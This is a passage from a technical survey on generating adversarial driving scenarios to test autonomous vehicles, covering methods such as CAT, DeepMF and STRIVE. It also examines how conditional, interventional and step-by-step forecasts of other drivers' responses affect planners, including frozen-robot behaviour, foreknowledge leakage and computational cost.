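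A tester can estimate in advance which scenes the independence assumption would affect most. The model in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) produces both marginal and conditional forecasts, and switches between them by turning off the input that carries the other driver's plan. Comparing the two forecasts gives the *mutual information* between the drivers' futures, which is zero when the futures are independent. A tester could rely on stored drives where it is near zero and simulate the candidates one by one where it is high. The Waymo scenes that CAT uses were chosen for their interactions, so few of them are likely to have mutual information near zero.

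### Human drivers around a different car

DenseTNT learned its marginal forecasts from recorded traffic, but a test puts a different driver in the ego vehicle, and other people might respond to that driver differently. If a cautious policy leaves long gaps, they will presumably cut in more often than the recordings suggest, and they may keep away from a car that weaves. The scene context contains only about a second of motion, which is too little to reveal the ego vehicle's driving habits.

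Zhang and colleagues call this factor the "traffic prior" and use it to keep attacks plausible. The mismatch is tolerable for that purpose, because the adversary has to do something a person might do, and it matters less how often people would do it around this particular car. But scores such as the total of 0.15 in the lane-change example don't estimate how often any real vehicle would crash, because they combine one population's habits with another driver's responses.

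The researchers behind ADV-0 offer a theoretical reply. They prove a lower bound on the return that a policy π would earn in real traffic:

J(π, real) ≥ J(π, adversarial) − [γ · √2 · V_max / (1 − γ)] · √KL

J is the policy's expected return, V_max is the largest possible return, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. KL measures how much the retrained generator differs from the original DenseTNT. A policy that does well against plausible attacks should therefore also do well on real roads.

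The proof assumes that the original generator closely approximates real traffic. It also shares CAT's one-way premise, drawing the other vehicles' whole trajectories from a distribution that depends on the scene and not on the ego vehicle's actions, so the bound covers only traffic that doesn't react to the ego vehicle. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, a common value, the term in square brackets is about 140 times V_max. Even a KL of 0.01 would subtract 14 times the largest possible return, which leaves no useful guarantee.

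An experiment in the same work is more reassuring. It tested trained policies on scenes with dangerous or unusual driving, which made up at most a fifth of 500 other recorded scenes. Each policy was tested once with the surrounding vehicles following their recorded paths and once with simple rules that made them react. When the vehicles reacted, the rate of near misses rose from 61% to 63% for policies trained with ADV-0, from 75% to 83% for those trained with CAT, and from 85% to 90% for those trained on unaltered recordings. The order stayed the same, so the advantage of adversarial training doesn't appear to depend on traffic that never reacts. The rules are much simpler than human drivers, which limits how well this result generalizes.

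### One attacker

CAT's propositions allow any number of adversaries, because their symbol for the adversary's trajectory stands for all of the surrounding vehicles together, but its algorithm allows only one. Even if most crashes involve only two road users, a third vehicle can affect the outcome without touching anyone. In the lane-change example, the ego vehicle can escape the hard cut-in only by swerving, which works 10% of the time. If it swerves into the lane the adversary has just left, a second car following in that lane would block its escape.

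Mei and colleagues object that CAT uses a single, fixed attacker, while the most effective attackers vary from scene to scene. In *LLM-attacker*, a language model writes a function that picks several attackers, and other language models suggest and make changes to it after a simulation measures how often the attackers succeed. However, the system multiplies the attackers' marginal probabilities, which treats their moves as independent, so two moves with a probability of 10% each get a joint probability of 1%. The true figure could be far higher if one car brakes sharply and the next swerves to avoid it, or close to zero if both cars need the same gap.

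*Challenger* (2025), which generates video of dangerous driving, adds attackers one at a time. It plans the first attacker, then treats the result as an ordinary scene and plans the next, so the second attacker can adapt to the first but not the reverse. The first attacker resembles the influencer in M2I, and the second resembles the reactor.

More attackers don't always make a scene more dangerous. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares scenes in which the paths of two, four or six vehicles were altered. Altering four produced the highest collision rate, 82%. The paper suggests that too many attackers turn a precise threat into "easily avoidable chaos."

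Wang and colleagues compared KG-ASG with a version that could also use up to three adversaries but had no language model to assign their roles. The unguided version caused collisions in 93.0% of scenes and the full system in 92.6%. But 43.6% of the unguided version's scenes contained several collisions, compared with none of the full system's. Several collisions in one scene make it hard to tell what the ego vehicle did wrong.

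Neither experiment compares one attacker with several against an ego vehicle that reacts. The 92.6% matches KG-ASG's result against the replay planner, which never tries to escape, so blocking its escape routes couldn't have helped. It is therefore unknown how much is lost by allowing only one attacker.

### The rest of the traffic

CAT states in the proof of its second proposition that a collision depends only on the trajectories of the ego vehicle and the adversary. This is true by definition if only a collision between those two counts. But other vehicles affect how the two can move. A car in the next lane may block a swerve, and a car close behind may hit the ego vehicle when it brakes. The adversary's best path may also run through a third vehicle. The predictors use these vehicles' past positions but not their future ones.

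CAT steers the other vehicles out of each other's way. This prevents absurd pile-ups, but it can also remove an obstacle that would have made the scene harder. Rejecting any attack that disturbs other traffic instead means that fewer attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues found that KG-ASG caused collisions in 96.2% of scenes without constraints and 92.6% with rules on road boundaries, traffic signals and contact with other vehicles. The rules cut the penalty score for hitting irrelevant objects from 1.72 to 0.02. CAT scored 2.47 on the same measure in an earlier comparison they cite. Ignoring the rest of the traffic therefore inflated KG-ASG's success rate by at most about four percentage points, since the other rules account for part of the difference.

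*LD-Scene* (2025) uses a language model to guide a diffusion model, which generates motion by gradually removing noise. It includes a term that keeps the other vehicles' driving realistic. Even so, the adversary's collision rate with third vehicles was 4.93%, compared with 0.66% for collisions among the other vehicles. Most of the unwanted contact came from the adversary, which is steered towards the ego vehicle and through whatever lies between them.

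### What replanning repairs

An adversary on a fixed path can't react to the ego vehicle. If the left-hand car starts a gentle cut-in and the ego vehicle brakes, the left-hand car still completes its lane change well ahead and drives away. If it can replan a second later, one of its new candidate trajectories may have it brake as it enters the lane, so the ego vehicle's braking can change what the adversary does.

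The chain rule shows why this helps. Divide the future into short intervals, and let X_t be everything that has happened up to the start of interval t. Then

P(Y_adv, Y_ego | X) = ∏_t P(y_adv,t | X_t) · P(y_ego,t | y_adv,t, X_t)

where y_adv,t and y_ego,t are the two vehicles' motions during that interval. Each vehicle's motion can depend on what the other did in earlier intervals. The one-way premise then has to hold only within an interval, which lasts one second in DeepMF's fastest version and half a second in CCFM. Drivers take roughly that long to react, so little mutual influence fits inside.

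But neither system's search evaluates this product. At each replanning step, DeepMF still scores whole trajectories over several seconds and assumes that the adversary will follow the one it chooses. It therefore predicts the ego vehicle's reply to a path that the adversary may abandon a second later. Replanning lets the adversary react to the ego vehicle, but not quite as a person would. A person who sees the gap closing will often give up the lane change, whereas DeepMF's adversary looks for the next likely way to collide. Against the IDM planner, replanning every second raised the collision rate only from 84% to 88%.

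The model in *Conditional Goal-oriented Trajectory Prediction for Interacting Vehicles with Vectorized Representation* (2022) also includes two-way influence in the forecast itself. It first predicts one vehicle's goal given the other's, so influence runs only one way at this stage. It then predicts both paths one time step at a time, so each vehicle can respond to the other.

*INTERACT* (2026) conditions SMART, an existing traffic model that also predicts step by step, on the ego vehicle's intended path without retraining it. According to the paper, most predictors still forecast from past motion alone, so they cannot model influence in both directions. A collision search could use such a model with the roles reversed, fixing the adversary's candidate path and letting the model move the ego vehicle and all other traffic. This would include the third vehicles that CAT leaves out, but the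 ego vehicle would still respond like a driver in the recordings unless the tested system's own program drove it.

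## Predicting another driver's response to the ego vehicle's plan

An autonomous vehicle on the road can run the collision search with the roles reversed. It generates several plans for itself, predicts how the other driver would respond to each, and checks every pair for a collision. The risk of plan i is

R(i) = Σ_j P(other j | ego i) · C(i, j)

Here P(other j | ego i) is the probability that the other driver takes trajectory j if the ego vehicle follows plan i, and C(i, j) is the collision likelihood from the earlier score. That score also included the probability of the adversary's own trajectory, a factor that drops out here because the ego vehicle chooses its plan.

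Collision risk can't be the only criterion for choosing a plan, because a stationary car has few collisions. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to move into the left lane while another car approaches from behind in that lane. If the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 5 for waiting, moving over now is better than waiting only if the other driver yields more than 95% of the time. A marginal forecast might give a 10% chance that the other driver slows down, because drivers seldom slow for a car that stays in its own lane. Moving over then has an expected penalty of 90, so the ego vehicle waits. In dense traffic it may wait at every gap, which roboticists call the *frozen robot problem*.

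A conditional forecast might instead give a 98% chance that the other driver yields if the ego vehicle moves over. The expected cost falls to 2, so the ego vehicle moves over. A planner that judged each plan by its worst outcome would still wait, since the other driver might not yield.

*PRECOG* (2019) was an early attempt to forecast how other road users would respond to a robot's goal, but it did not cover executing the plans. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) built such forecasts into a planner. The planner first generates 10 to 30 plans, each a smooth five-second curve, by combining the available lanes with target speeds from a full stop to the speed limit. For each plan, a neural network predicts several joint futures for the surrounding vehicles. A cost function then adds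 up terms for speed, comfort, distance to other cars and the probability of a collision.

Huang and colleagues didn't set the weights of these terms by hand. They treated a human driver's choice as random, with probability

P(plan i) = exp(r_i) / Σ_n exp(r_n)

where r_i is the negative of the plan's cost, and adjusted the weights until the paths that people really drove became as probable as possible. With conditional forecasts, both the predictions and the chosen plans came closer to the recordings than with forecasts that took no account of the plan. This is only indirect evidence for a planner, because recordings show how others responded to the path someone drove, never how they would have responded to the rejected ones.

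### Conditional behavior prediction

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* presents a model that predicts what other drivers will do if one vehicle, the *query*, follows a given path. The model takes as input the lanes, the traffic lights, the recent motion of the surrounding road users and the query's complete future path. For each of up to 20 nearby vehicles, it outputs a set of possible trajectories, with a probability for each trajectory and a margin of uncertainty around each point.

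The model produces a 15-second forecast in one pass. Its designers rejected step-by-step prediction because small errors accumulate over the steps, the variety of the samples is hard to control, and it takes too much computation with many vehicles. They also considered random sampling risky in a safety-critical system.

The model was trained on 19 million scenes from Waymo's own driving data. In 95% of the samples, the network received the path that one randomly chosen vehicle later took. In the other 5% it received no path, so it also learned to make marginal forecasts. Over more than eight million pairs of vehicles, providing the path reduced the average position error from 3.49 to 3.14 meters, or about 10%. On the public Argoverse dataset the reduction was only 0.8%.

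The mutual information described earlier is built from the divergence between the other driver's two forecasts for a query path a:

D(a) = Σ_b P(b | a) · log [ P(b | a) / P(b) ]

In the merging example, the chance of yielding rises from 10% to 98%, so D is about 2.2. Averaging D over the query vehicle's possible paths gives the mutual information, which the paper calls the *interactivity score*. In practice, the researchers averaged over the six most probable paths.

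The score can help an autonomous vehicle choose which cars to pay attention to. When researchers removed all but a few cars from a scene, the autonomous vehicle's own path was easier to predict if they kept the highest-scoring cars than if they kept the nearest ones. This held for up to four cars, beyond which keeping the nearest worked better. The score tended to pick the cars ahead and behind in the same lane, while choosing by distance also picked cars several lanes away.

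A pair of cars can score high even if neither driver influenced the other. For example, the researchers' measures selected two cars slowing side by side at an intersection because the traffic light had changed. The model had correctly learned that cars in this situation tend to brake together, but if a planner queried it about the ego vehicle braking in the middle of a block, it might forecast that the neighboring car would brake too. The paper acknowledges that the model can't distinguish correlation from causation, and suggests first checking whether someone would be likely to drive the queried path.

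### A driver who knows the plan in advance

A network that receives the ego vehicle's whole planned path can use the ego's position at the fifth second to predict what the other driver does in the first second. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) explained in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that this is dangerous for a planner because the forecast assumes the other driver knows the plan in advance, whereas a real driver sees it only as it happens.

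They demonstrated the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 meters from the point where their paths cross. The human driver travels at 8 meters a second and the robot at 5. In ordinary traffic, both would follow the Intelligent Driver Model with random variation in their acceleration. Whichever car would arrive sooner at its current speed has priority, and the other prepares to stop at the crossing point. The human would arrive in 1.9 seconds and the robot in 3, so the human starts with priority.

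The robot, however, follows a fixed plan. It accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s, which takes 1 second and 7.5 meters, then covers the remaining 7.5 meters in 0.75 seconds, so it reaches the crossing after 1.75 seconds. If the human driver kept a steady speed, the human's car would arrive 0.125 seconds later, with only a meter between the two cars' reference points. The robot gains priority after roughly 0.8 seconds. By then the human is about 8 meters from the crossing and would have to brake at about 4 m/s² to stop in time.

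Tang and colleagues compared two forecasts of the next two seconds, using 10,000 simulated trials. In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. In the other, the robot carried out the plan while the human reacted step by step. Some drivers didn't yield, and some runs ended in collisions. Those who did yield began braking much later than in the conditional forecast.

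The false certainty arises because drivers in the data chose their paths partly in response to other cars. A driver without priority rarely accelerates hard towards a crossing unless the other car is already slowing, so seeing the whole path is strong evidence that the other driver yielded. The same path is not evidence of yielding when a planner imposes it on the ego vehicle, because the planner would accelerate whether or not anyone yielded.

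Statisticians distinguish *observing* a value from *intervening* to set it, and write the second as do(x). Let x be the ego vehicle's path and y the other driver's, both cut into short steps, and suppose that each driver reacts only to earlier steps. If the ego vehicle follows x regardless, the probability of the other driver's path is

P(y | do(x)) = ∏_t P(y_t | y_<t, x_<t)

where x_<t stands for the ego vehicle's steps before time t. Tang and colleagues call a forecast of this quantity *interventional prediction*. The chain rule connects it to the conditional forecast:

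P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)) · ∏_t P(x_t | x_<t, y_<t) / P(x)

The product on the right is the probability that a driver in recorded traffic drives x while the other car drives y. Conditioning therefore gives extra weight to responses that would have made a human driver more likely to choose the plan.

In the merging example, suppose that 70% of drivers would yield if the ego vehicle moved over whether or not they were already making room, and that human drivers make this move 20 times as often when the other car is making room as when it isn't. Yielding then has a weight of 0.7 × 20 = 14, and not yielding has a weight of 0.3. The conditional forecast therefore gives a 98% chance of yielding (14 / 14.3), which is why the ego vehicle merged.

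| Forecast | What it estimates | Chance of yielding | Expected cost of moving over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | What the other driver will do in this scene | 10% | 90 |
| Conditional | What the other driver did in cases where someone drove this path | 98% | 2 |
| Interventional | What the other driver would do if the ego vehicle drove this path regardless | 70% | 30 |

With the interventional forecast, the ego vehicle waits, since waiting costs only 5.

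### Testing a model for foreknowledge

Nobody can check an interventional forecast directly against recordings, because the recorded drivers were all reacting to each other. Tang and colleagues instead looked for cases where the later part of the ego vehicle's path improves the prediction of the other driver's earlier motion. In an interventional forecast it shouldn't, because the later path can't affect that earlier motion.

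They tested this on Trajectron++, a prediction model that accepts the ego vehicle's future path, using the nuScenes dataset of recorded driving. They cut the six-second path into three segments of two seconds and measured how much each one improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The measure was the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. For the second segment it is

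φ₂ = ⅓ [v(2) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(1,2) − v(1)] + ⅙ [v(2,3) − v(3)] + ⅓ [v(1,2,3) − v(1,3)]

where v is the model's accuracy when it receives only the listed segments. Tang and colleagues replaced the missing segments with samples of what the ego vehicle might plausibly have done.

The first segment reduced the position error at the end of the two seconds by 3.3 centimeters. The second and third reduced it by 1.2 and 1.1 centimeters, although they came entirely after that moment. This information leaked through a part of the network that condenses the whole path into a single summary before the forecast begins. After Tang and colleagues blocked the leak, while still feeding the path into the forecast one step at a time, the first segment reduced the error by 1.6 centimeters and the later segments did not reduce it.

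These averages are small, with a wide spread between scenes, so they show that the leak exists but give little evidence of how often it would cause a crash. Tang and colleagues expect harm mainly in highly interactive scenes, which make up a small share of traffic.

Standard accuracy scores don't reveal the fault. The leaking model improved the likelihood of the true paths by 13.4% over a version that received no ego path, while the repaired model improved it by only 4.8%. The two models' distance errors were almost the same. A benchmark that ranked models by likelihood would therefore rank the leaking model above the repaired one. Tang and colleagues propose disqualifying any model whose later segments contribute more than a small threshold, and comparing accuracy only among the rest.

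They add that passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A planner may query the model about paths that no human driver would take, and the model hasn't learned how people respond to those. They recommend a separate check that flags unfamiliar plans, so that a planner doesn't choose a plan merely because its forecast is wrongly favorable.

### Predicting one step at a time

The remedy is to build the forecast in the order events happen. *MotionLM* describes a Waymo model that does this using the same method as language models. It represents each vehicle's motion as a series of moves chosen from a vocabulary of 169, with one move every half second, roughly a driver's reaction time. At each step it samples a move for every vehicle at once, using only earlier moves.

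To predict how others would respond to a plan, a user replaces the ego vehicle's sampled moves with the planned ones and lets the model generate everyone else's. The other driver's move at the third second depends on the first three seconds of the plan but not on anything after them. In one example, the model predicted that a pedestrian would cross the road when no path was fixed, but that the pedestrian would wait when the researchers fixed the path of a turning car.

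Another version, which leaks the query vehicle's full path, was used to measure the difference between the two kinds of conditioning on the Waymo dataset.

| Forecast for the other road user | Final error (m) | Miss rate | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.224 | 0.141 | 0.395 |
| Conditional, step by step | 1.203 | 0.138 | 0.410 |
| Conditional, whole path in advance | 1.180 | 0.134 | 0.427 |

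Conditioning step by step raised the Soft mAP by 3.7%, while conditioning on the whole path raised it by 8.2%. More than half of the 8.2% gain therefore came from information that the other road user didn't have. M2I's conditional predictor also receives the influencer's whole path, so part of its large gain in accuracy probably comes from the same kind of information.

The extra accuracy may not help a planner and can even mislead it. Suppose an autonomous vehicle has stopped behind another car, and its plan is to drive forward into the space that car occupies. In recorded traffic, the car behind moves off because the car in front has moved. A model that receives the whole plan can therefore predict that the front car is about to leave, and rate the plan as safe. In the step-by-step forecast, the front car has no reason to move, so the plan ends in a rear-end collision.

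Step-by-step prediction doesn't solve the traffic light problem. The MotionLM paper doesn't claim that the model captures causes, because a recording may leave out something that influenced both drivers. If two drivers brake for an ambulance that the recording doesn't include, and one reacts half a second earlier, the model can learn that the first driver's braking makes the second brake. The order of events is right, but the forecast would be wrong if the ego vehicle braked for no reason. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about learned simulators in general. Conditioning on an action doesn't by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took, and stronger claims need explicit assumptions about causes.

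### Simulated drivers and rough plans

Another way to respect the order of events is to simulate the other drivers. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, trained a driver model and used a copy of it to control each surrounding vehicle. Every fifth of a second, each copy observes its surroundings within 30 meters and chooses an acceleration and a steering angle. The autonomous vehicle follows its plan while the others react, and the plan can change during the simulation if they respond badly to it.

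A simulated driver soon meets situations that no recorded driver was in. Konstantinidis and colleagues compared two ways of training a driver model on 931 minutes of recorded traffic. One model learned to copy the recorded drivers. The other learned a reward that explains their driving, then was trained in simulation to maximize it. After ten simulated seconds, 10.61% of the vehicles driven by the first model had collided and 5.88% had left the road, compared with 0.65% and 0.23% for the second. Both models' vehicles ended about 14 meters from the recorded positions, so training in simulation greatly reduced collisions and road departures without making the predicted positions much more accurate.

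In one scene at an all-way stop, a car waits to turn right while an oncoming driver wants to turn left into the same road. If the first car goes, the simulated oncoming driver slows for it. If the first car instead brakes for five seconds, the oncoming driver turns, and a third driver can set off earlier. The two simulations are nearly identical for the first two seconds, as they should be, because the other drivers have not yet seen any difference. The first car went in the recording, so the simulation in which it brakes is plausible but unverified.

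Each new plan needs a new forecast, which limits how many plans a vehicle can consider. *INTERACT* avoids forecasting for every plan by assuming that drivers respond more to a maneuver's general intent than to its exact path. Its planner prepares five rough plans, called anchors, that differ in lane and speed, and makes one step-by-step forecast of the surrounding traffic for each. It then tests many variations of each anchor against that anchor's fixed forecast, penalizing variations that stray too far from the anchor.

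Removing the penalty raised the vehicle's progress score by 4.0 points on a set of hard scenes in nuPlan, a driving simulator built from recorded traffic. But its score for keeping a safe time gap fell by 6.3 points on those scenes and by 6.7 on a set of lane changes. The planner was choosing bold variations while assuming that others would respond to the milder anchor. This separate source of overconfidence remains even when no information leaks backwards in time.

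*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* still gives the network each rough plan as a complete future path, so the forecast can in principle use the end of the plan to predict the beginning of the other driver's response. This flaw may do less harm with rough plans, because the other driver may know from a turn signal that the ego vehicle intends to turn left, though not when the turn will begin.

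### Planners that use or avoid conditional forecasts

Step-by-step forecasts can still lead a planner to expect too much cooperation. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that conditioning on the ego vehicle's plan treats the ego vehicle as the leader and everyone else as followers who will adapt to avoid a crash.

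The test used nuPlan, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five planners used the same step-by-step traffic model, SMART, so differences between them didn't come from foreknowledge. In merges from an on-ramp, three planners that conditioned their predictions on the ego vehicle's motion crashed in 15% to 25% of runs. A planner that used marginal forecasts crashed in 10% of runs but took longer to merge. One of the three conditional planners kept only the most probable response to each plan, which in the merging example would mean treating a 70% chance of yielding as a certainty.

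Mustafa and colleagues' own planner had no crashes in 20 runs, while the planners it was compared with had three to five in 20 runs each. This result is encouraging, but so few runs give only an imprecise comparison. The planner samples several responses to each candidate plan, weights them by their probability, and adds a heavy penalty when the resulting collision risk exceeds a threshold. It also favors plans that reveal the other driver's intentions, such as edging towards the lane to see whether the driver is likely to yield.

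Other planners do without a conditional predictor. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, start with marginal forecasts for the other vehicles and a set of plans for the ego vehicle. They then treat the scene as a game in which each vehicle in turn reweights its own candidate trajectories in response to the others:

w_new = w_old · exp(c · R)

R rewards progress and comfort and penalizes trajectories that collide with, or come too close to, trajectories that currently have high weights for the other vehicles. After a few rounds, the weights approach an equilibrium in which no vehicle gains by changing its choice alone. The vehicles influence each other's choices, although no network takes any vehicle's future path as input.

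This method relies on an assumption about what other drivers want. To reduce the harm when that assumption is wrong, the planner uses the factor c, a number between 0 and 1 for each driver. It sets c by comparing the driver's recent motion with two forecasts, the original one and the one adjusted by the game. If a driver doesn't make room as the game predicted, c falls, the weights barely change, and the planner returns to the cautious marginal forecast. On lane changes in interPlan, a benchmark of difficult scenes, this method beat earlier planners by 11%.

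The benefit of forecasting the response depends on the scene. *INTERACT* tests its planner with conditional forecasts, with unconditional forecasts from the same model that ignore the plan, and with the assumption that every car keeps its current speed. On nuPlan's hard scenes, the planner did about as well with unconditional forecasts as with conditional ones, scoring 0.14 points higher. On 30 interPlan lane changes, the conditional version scored 89.07, and the other two scored 4.36 and 3.79 points lower. Most of the loss without conditioning came from slower progress, as the frozen robot problem would suggest.

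*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) found that giving existing planners perfect knowledge of the future did not improve their driving. It concluded that better forecasts don't help a planner that has no good plan to choose. It also found that many planners trained to imitate people produced worse candidate plans than a simple rule for following the lane.

All of these results depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. If the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the simulation gives a planner little information about how people react when a car cuts in. *nuPlan-R* (2025) therefore replaces those cars with learned driver models that respond to the ego vehicle ten times a second. This makes the test more realistic, but these models are also trained on recorded driving and can make the same mistakes as the predictor.

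### Drivers who would not yield

Even a perfect interventional forecast describes ordinary drivers. Most people will slow down briefly to avoid a crash, so the recordings mostly show drivers braking when a car moves in front of them. A hostile driver might speed up to close the gap, and a driver looking at a phone might do nothing, but both are too rare in the data to affect the forecast much. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of yielding, that is an average over drivers, and the one behind the ego vehicle may never yield.

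Worst-case selection drops the average. For each plan, it looks for the other driver's most damaging response, and it picks the plan for which that response does least harm:

choose i to minimize max_j C(i, j)

This places a collision search inside the planner, and the ego vehicle tries to choose a plan for which the search finds no collision. It protects against both hostile and inattentive drivers because it doesn't depend on how likely their behavior is. But the planner must limit the responses it considers, because a car in the next lane could always swerve into the ego vehicle. Without a limit, almost every plan fails and the robot freezes again. The planner can take the limit from the marginal forecast, for instance by ignoring any trajectory below a set probability.

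*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses a generative model to produce sensor errors that would lead the other car into a collision. At every step, the planner computes the actions that keep the ego vehicle as far as possible from the nearest position the other car reaches in any of these cases. Both cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so the method suits a normal driver who misjudges the scene better than it suits one who wants to crash.

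A compromise is to mix the two kinds of driver. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) evaluates each plan against

P_mix = (1 − w) · P_normal + w · P_adversarial

Unlike the normal forecast, the adversarial forecast depends on the ego vehicle's plan, because an attacker would respond to it. The weight w sets how much the adversarial forecast counts in the expected cost. In the merging example, the optimistic forecast gives moving over an expected cost of 2. If the adversarial forecast always predicts a collision, the cost at w = 0.01 is about 3 and the ego vehicle still moves over. Once w exceeds about 0.03, the cost passes 5 and the vehicle waits. A small w is therefore enough to change a decision based on an overconfident forecast. Recordings of ordinary traffic can't determine the right w, because it depends on how cautious a car should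 be.

A planner can also be trained against the worst case. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) sets up a game in which a planner tries to maximize a mixture of progress and safety while a learned traffic model tries to minimize it. The game keeps the planner from becoming timid by letting only a few vehicles attack at once and requiring the planner to stay close to a reference planner that drives normally.

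### The same flaw in DeepMF's forecast

Knowing the adversary's future path also affects the search for attacks. Li and colleagues give DeepMF's conditional network the adversary's whole path, so the network can use the end of a cut-in to predict how the ego vehicle drives before it starts. Recorded drivers often cut in after a gap has opened, so the forecast will tend to show the ego vehicle making room before the cut-in, which the tested system has no reason to do.

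An autonomous vehicle that expects too much cooperation may drive into a crash, whereas a tester who expects too much evasion overlooks attacks that would have worked. The scores of sudden moves are affected most, because these moves depend on surprise. In the scored lane change, the hard cut-in had a score of 0.09, and the ego vehicle could escape it only by swerving, which had a probability of 0.1. If foreknowledge of the cut-in raised that probability to 0.5, the score would drop to 0.05. The gentle cut-in, at 0.06, would then have the highest score unless its own score fell as well, and the tester would never run the more dangerous attack.

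Replanning every second limits the effect of this error and the network's others, but a hard cut-in may be nearly over by the next search. Li and colleagues didn't try a step-by-step predictor in place of the network. That comparison would show how many attacks DeepMF misses.

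## Computational cost

DeepMF's conditional network has to make a new forecast for every adversary candidate, an expense that CAT avoids by reusing stored drives.

Let M be the number of adversary candidates, N the number of ego trajectories compared with each candidate, and T the number of time steps. Every search starts with one marginal forecast, which produces all M candidates, and ends with up to M × N × T overlap checks, one for each pair of trajectories at each time step. CAT has M = 32, N = 5 and T = 80, which makes 160 pairs and at most 12,800 checks. The number is lower if the program stops checking a pair at its first overlap.

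The table compares three ways of estimating the ego vehicle's response to 32 candidates.

| Source of the ego vehicle's response | Network forecasts | New simulated drives | Overlap checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored drives (CAT) | 1 | 0 | up to 12,800 |
| Conditional predictor (DeepMF's design) | 33 | 0 | up to 2,560 × N |
| Simulating every candidate | 1 | 32 | made by the simulator |

The overlap checks should take the least computation. Each check projects the eight corners of two rectangles onto four directions, which takes roughly a hundred multiplications and additions. All 12,800 checks need a few million operations at most, and a processor can finish them in milliseconds if the program runs them as a batch. A Python loop that runs them one by one can take a hundred times as long.

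Simulating drives takes far longer. At MetaDrive's top speed of 300 steps a second on a standard PC, an 80-step drive takes 0.27 seconds, and all 32 candidates take about 8.5 seconds. At that speed, the 12,800 drives used to test ADV-0's estimates would take one PC nearly an hour.

### What the published times include

Zhang and colleagues timed several attack methods on the same scenes. The adapted M2I took 0.41 seconds per scene. CAT took 0.66 seconds with one stored drive and 3.34 seconds with five. STRIVE, which improves an attack through many small changes, took 153 seconds. They don't report the hardware or break down these times.

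CAT's times may include driving the ego vehicle through the scene, perhaps with a new forecast for each drive. That would explain why M2I finishes a quarter of a second sooner, about the time MetaDrive needs for one drive, even though M2I runs a conditional network that CAT doesn't need. It would also explain why CAT's time with five drives is almost exactly five times its time with one, although a single forecast could serve all five. Another possible reason for the fivefold increase is a slow loop over the overlap checks, if each check took about 0.26 milliseconds.

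The figure of 3.34 seconds per attack probably overstates what CAT adds to training, because the policy has to drive through the scenes anyway. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that training a policy with CAT for a million steps took 4.0 hours on two NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards. That is 1.15 seconds for every eight seconds of driving, including simulation, learning and the search for attacks. A million steps make 12,500 full-length drives. At 3.34 seconds each, the attacks alone would have taken 11.6 hours, or nearly six hours if CAT had attacked in only half of the drives. The researchers may also have used a faster version of the code.

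STRIVE takes 153 seconds per scene, so generating 12,500 attacks would take 22 days. It can produce a fixed set of test scenes, but it is too slow for closed-loop training.

### Why STRIVE is slow

Rempe, Philion and colleagues, in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, describe STRIVE as a search through a learned model of traffic. The model represents each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder network turns these vectors into trajectories. STRIVE starts from the recorded scene and adjusts the vectors until a vehicle collides with the ego vehicle. Each round of adjustment has four steps:

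1. The decoder produces the trajectories of all vehicles one time step at a time. At every time step, each vehicle's representation takes in information from all the others.
2. The tested planner drives the ego vehicle through this traffic.
3. STRIVE calculates a loss that falls as another vehicle gets closer to the ego vehicle, and rises if the traffic becomes unlikely or other vehicles collide with each other.
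4. It traces the effect of each latent vector on the loss back through all the time steps, and changes the vectors slightly to reduce the loss.

STRIVE must run its optimization rounds one after another because each starts from the vectors the previous round produced. CAT's 32 candidates are independent, so a GPU can process them together.

STRIVE doesn't choose an adversary in advance. It weights every vehicle i at every time t by its distance d from the ego vehicle:

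δ(i, t) = exp(−d(i, t)) / Σ exp(−d)

The sum runs over all vehicles and times. A car that comes within 2 meters of the ego vehicle gets about 55 times the weight of one that is 6 meters away, so the search concentrates on the car that is already closest. STRIVE also penalizes that car less for unlikely driving, because its traffic model learned from recordings without collisions, and Rempe and colleagues found that a strong penalty made it hard for any vehicle to hit the ego vehicle.

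STRIVE's extra computation time has two benefits. After finding a collision, STRIVE runs another optimization to look for an ego trajectory that would have avoided it, and if there is none, it discards the scene as useless for improving the planner. CAT and DeepMF have no such check. STRIVE can also adjust every vehicle at once and isn't limited to a list of candidate trajectories.

Rempe and colleagues report that STRIVE takes six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles when used with their rule-based planner. Later papers report times for STRIVE from under ten seconds, in *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), to over ten minutes, in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025). The table shows each paper's time for STRIVE next to its time for a newer method.

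| Source of the times | Newer method | Newer method (s) | STRIVE (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CAT, one stored drive | 0.66 | 153.10 | 232 |
| Li and colleagues | DeepMF, one search | 1.39 | 187.61 | 135 |
| Liu and colleagues | Adv-BMT | 1.02 | 9.53 | 9 |
| *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* | Guided diffusion | 171.60 | 609.72 | 3.6 |

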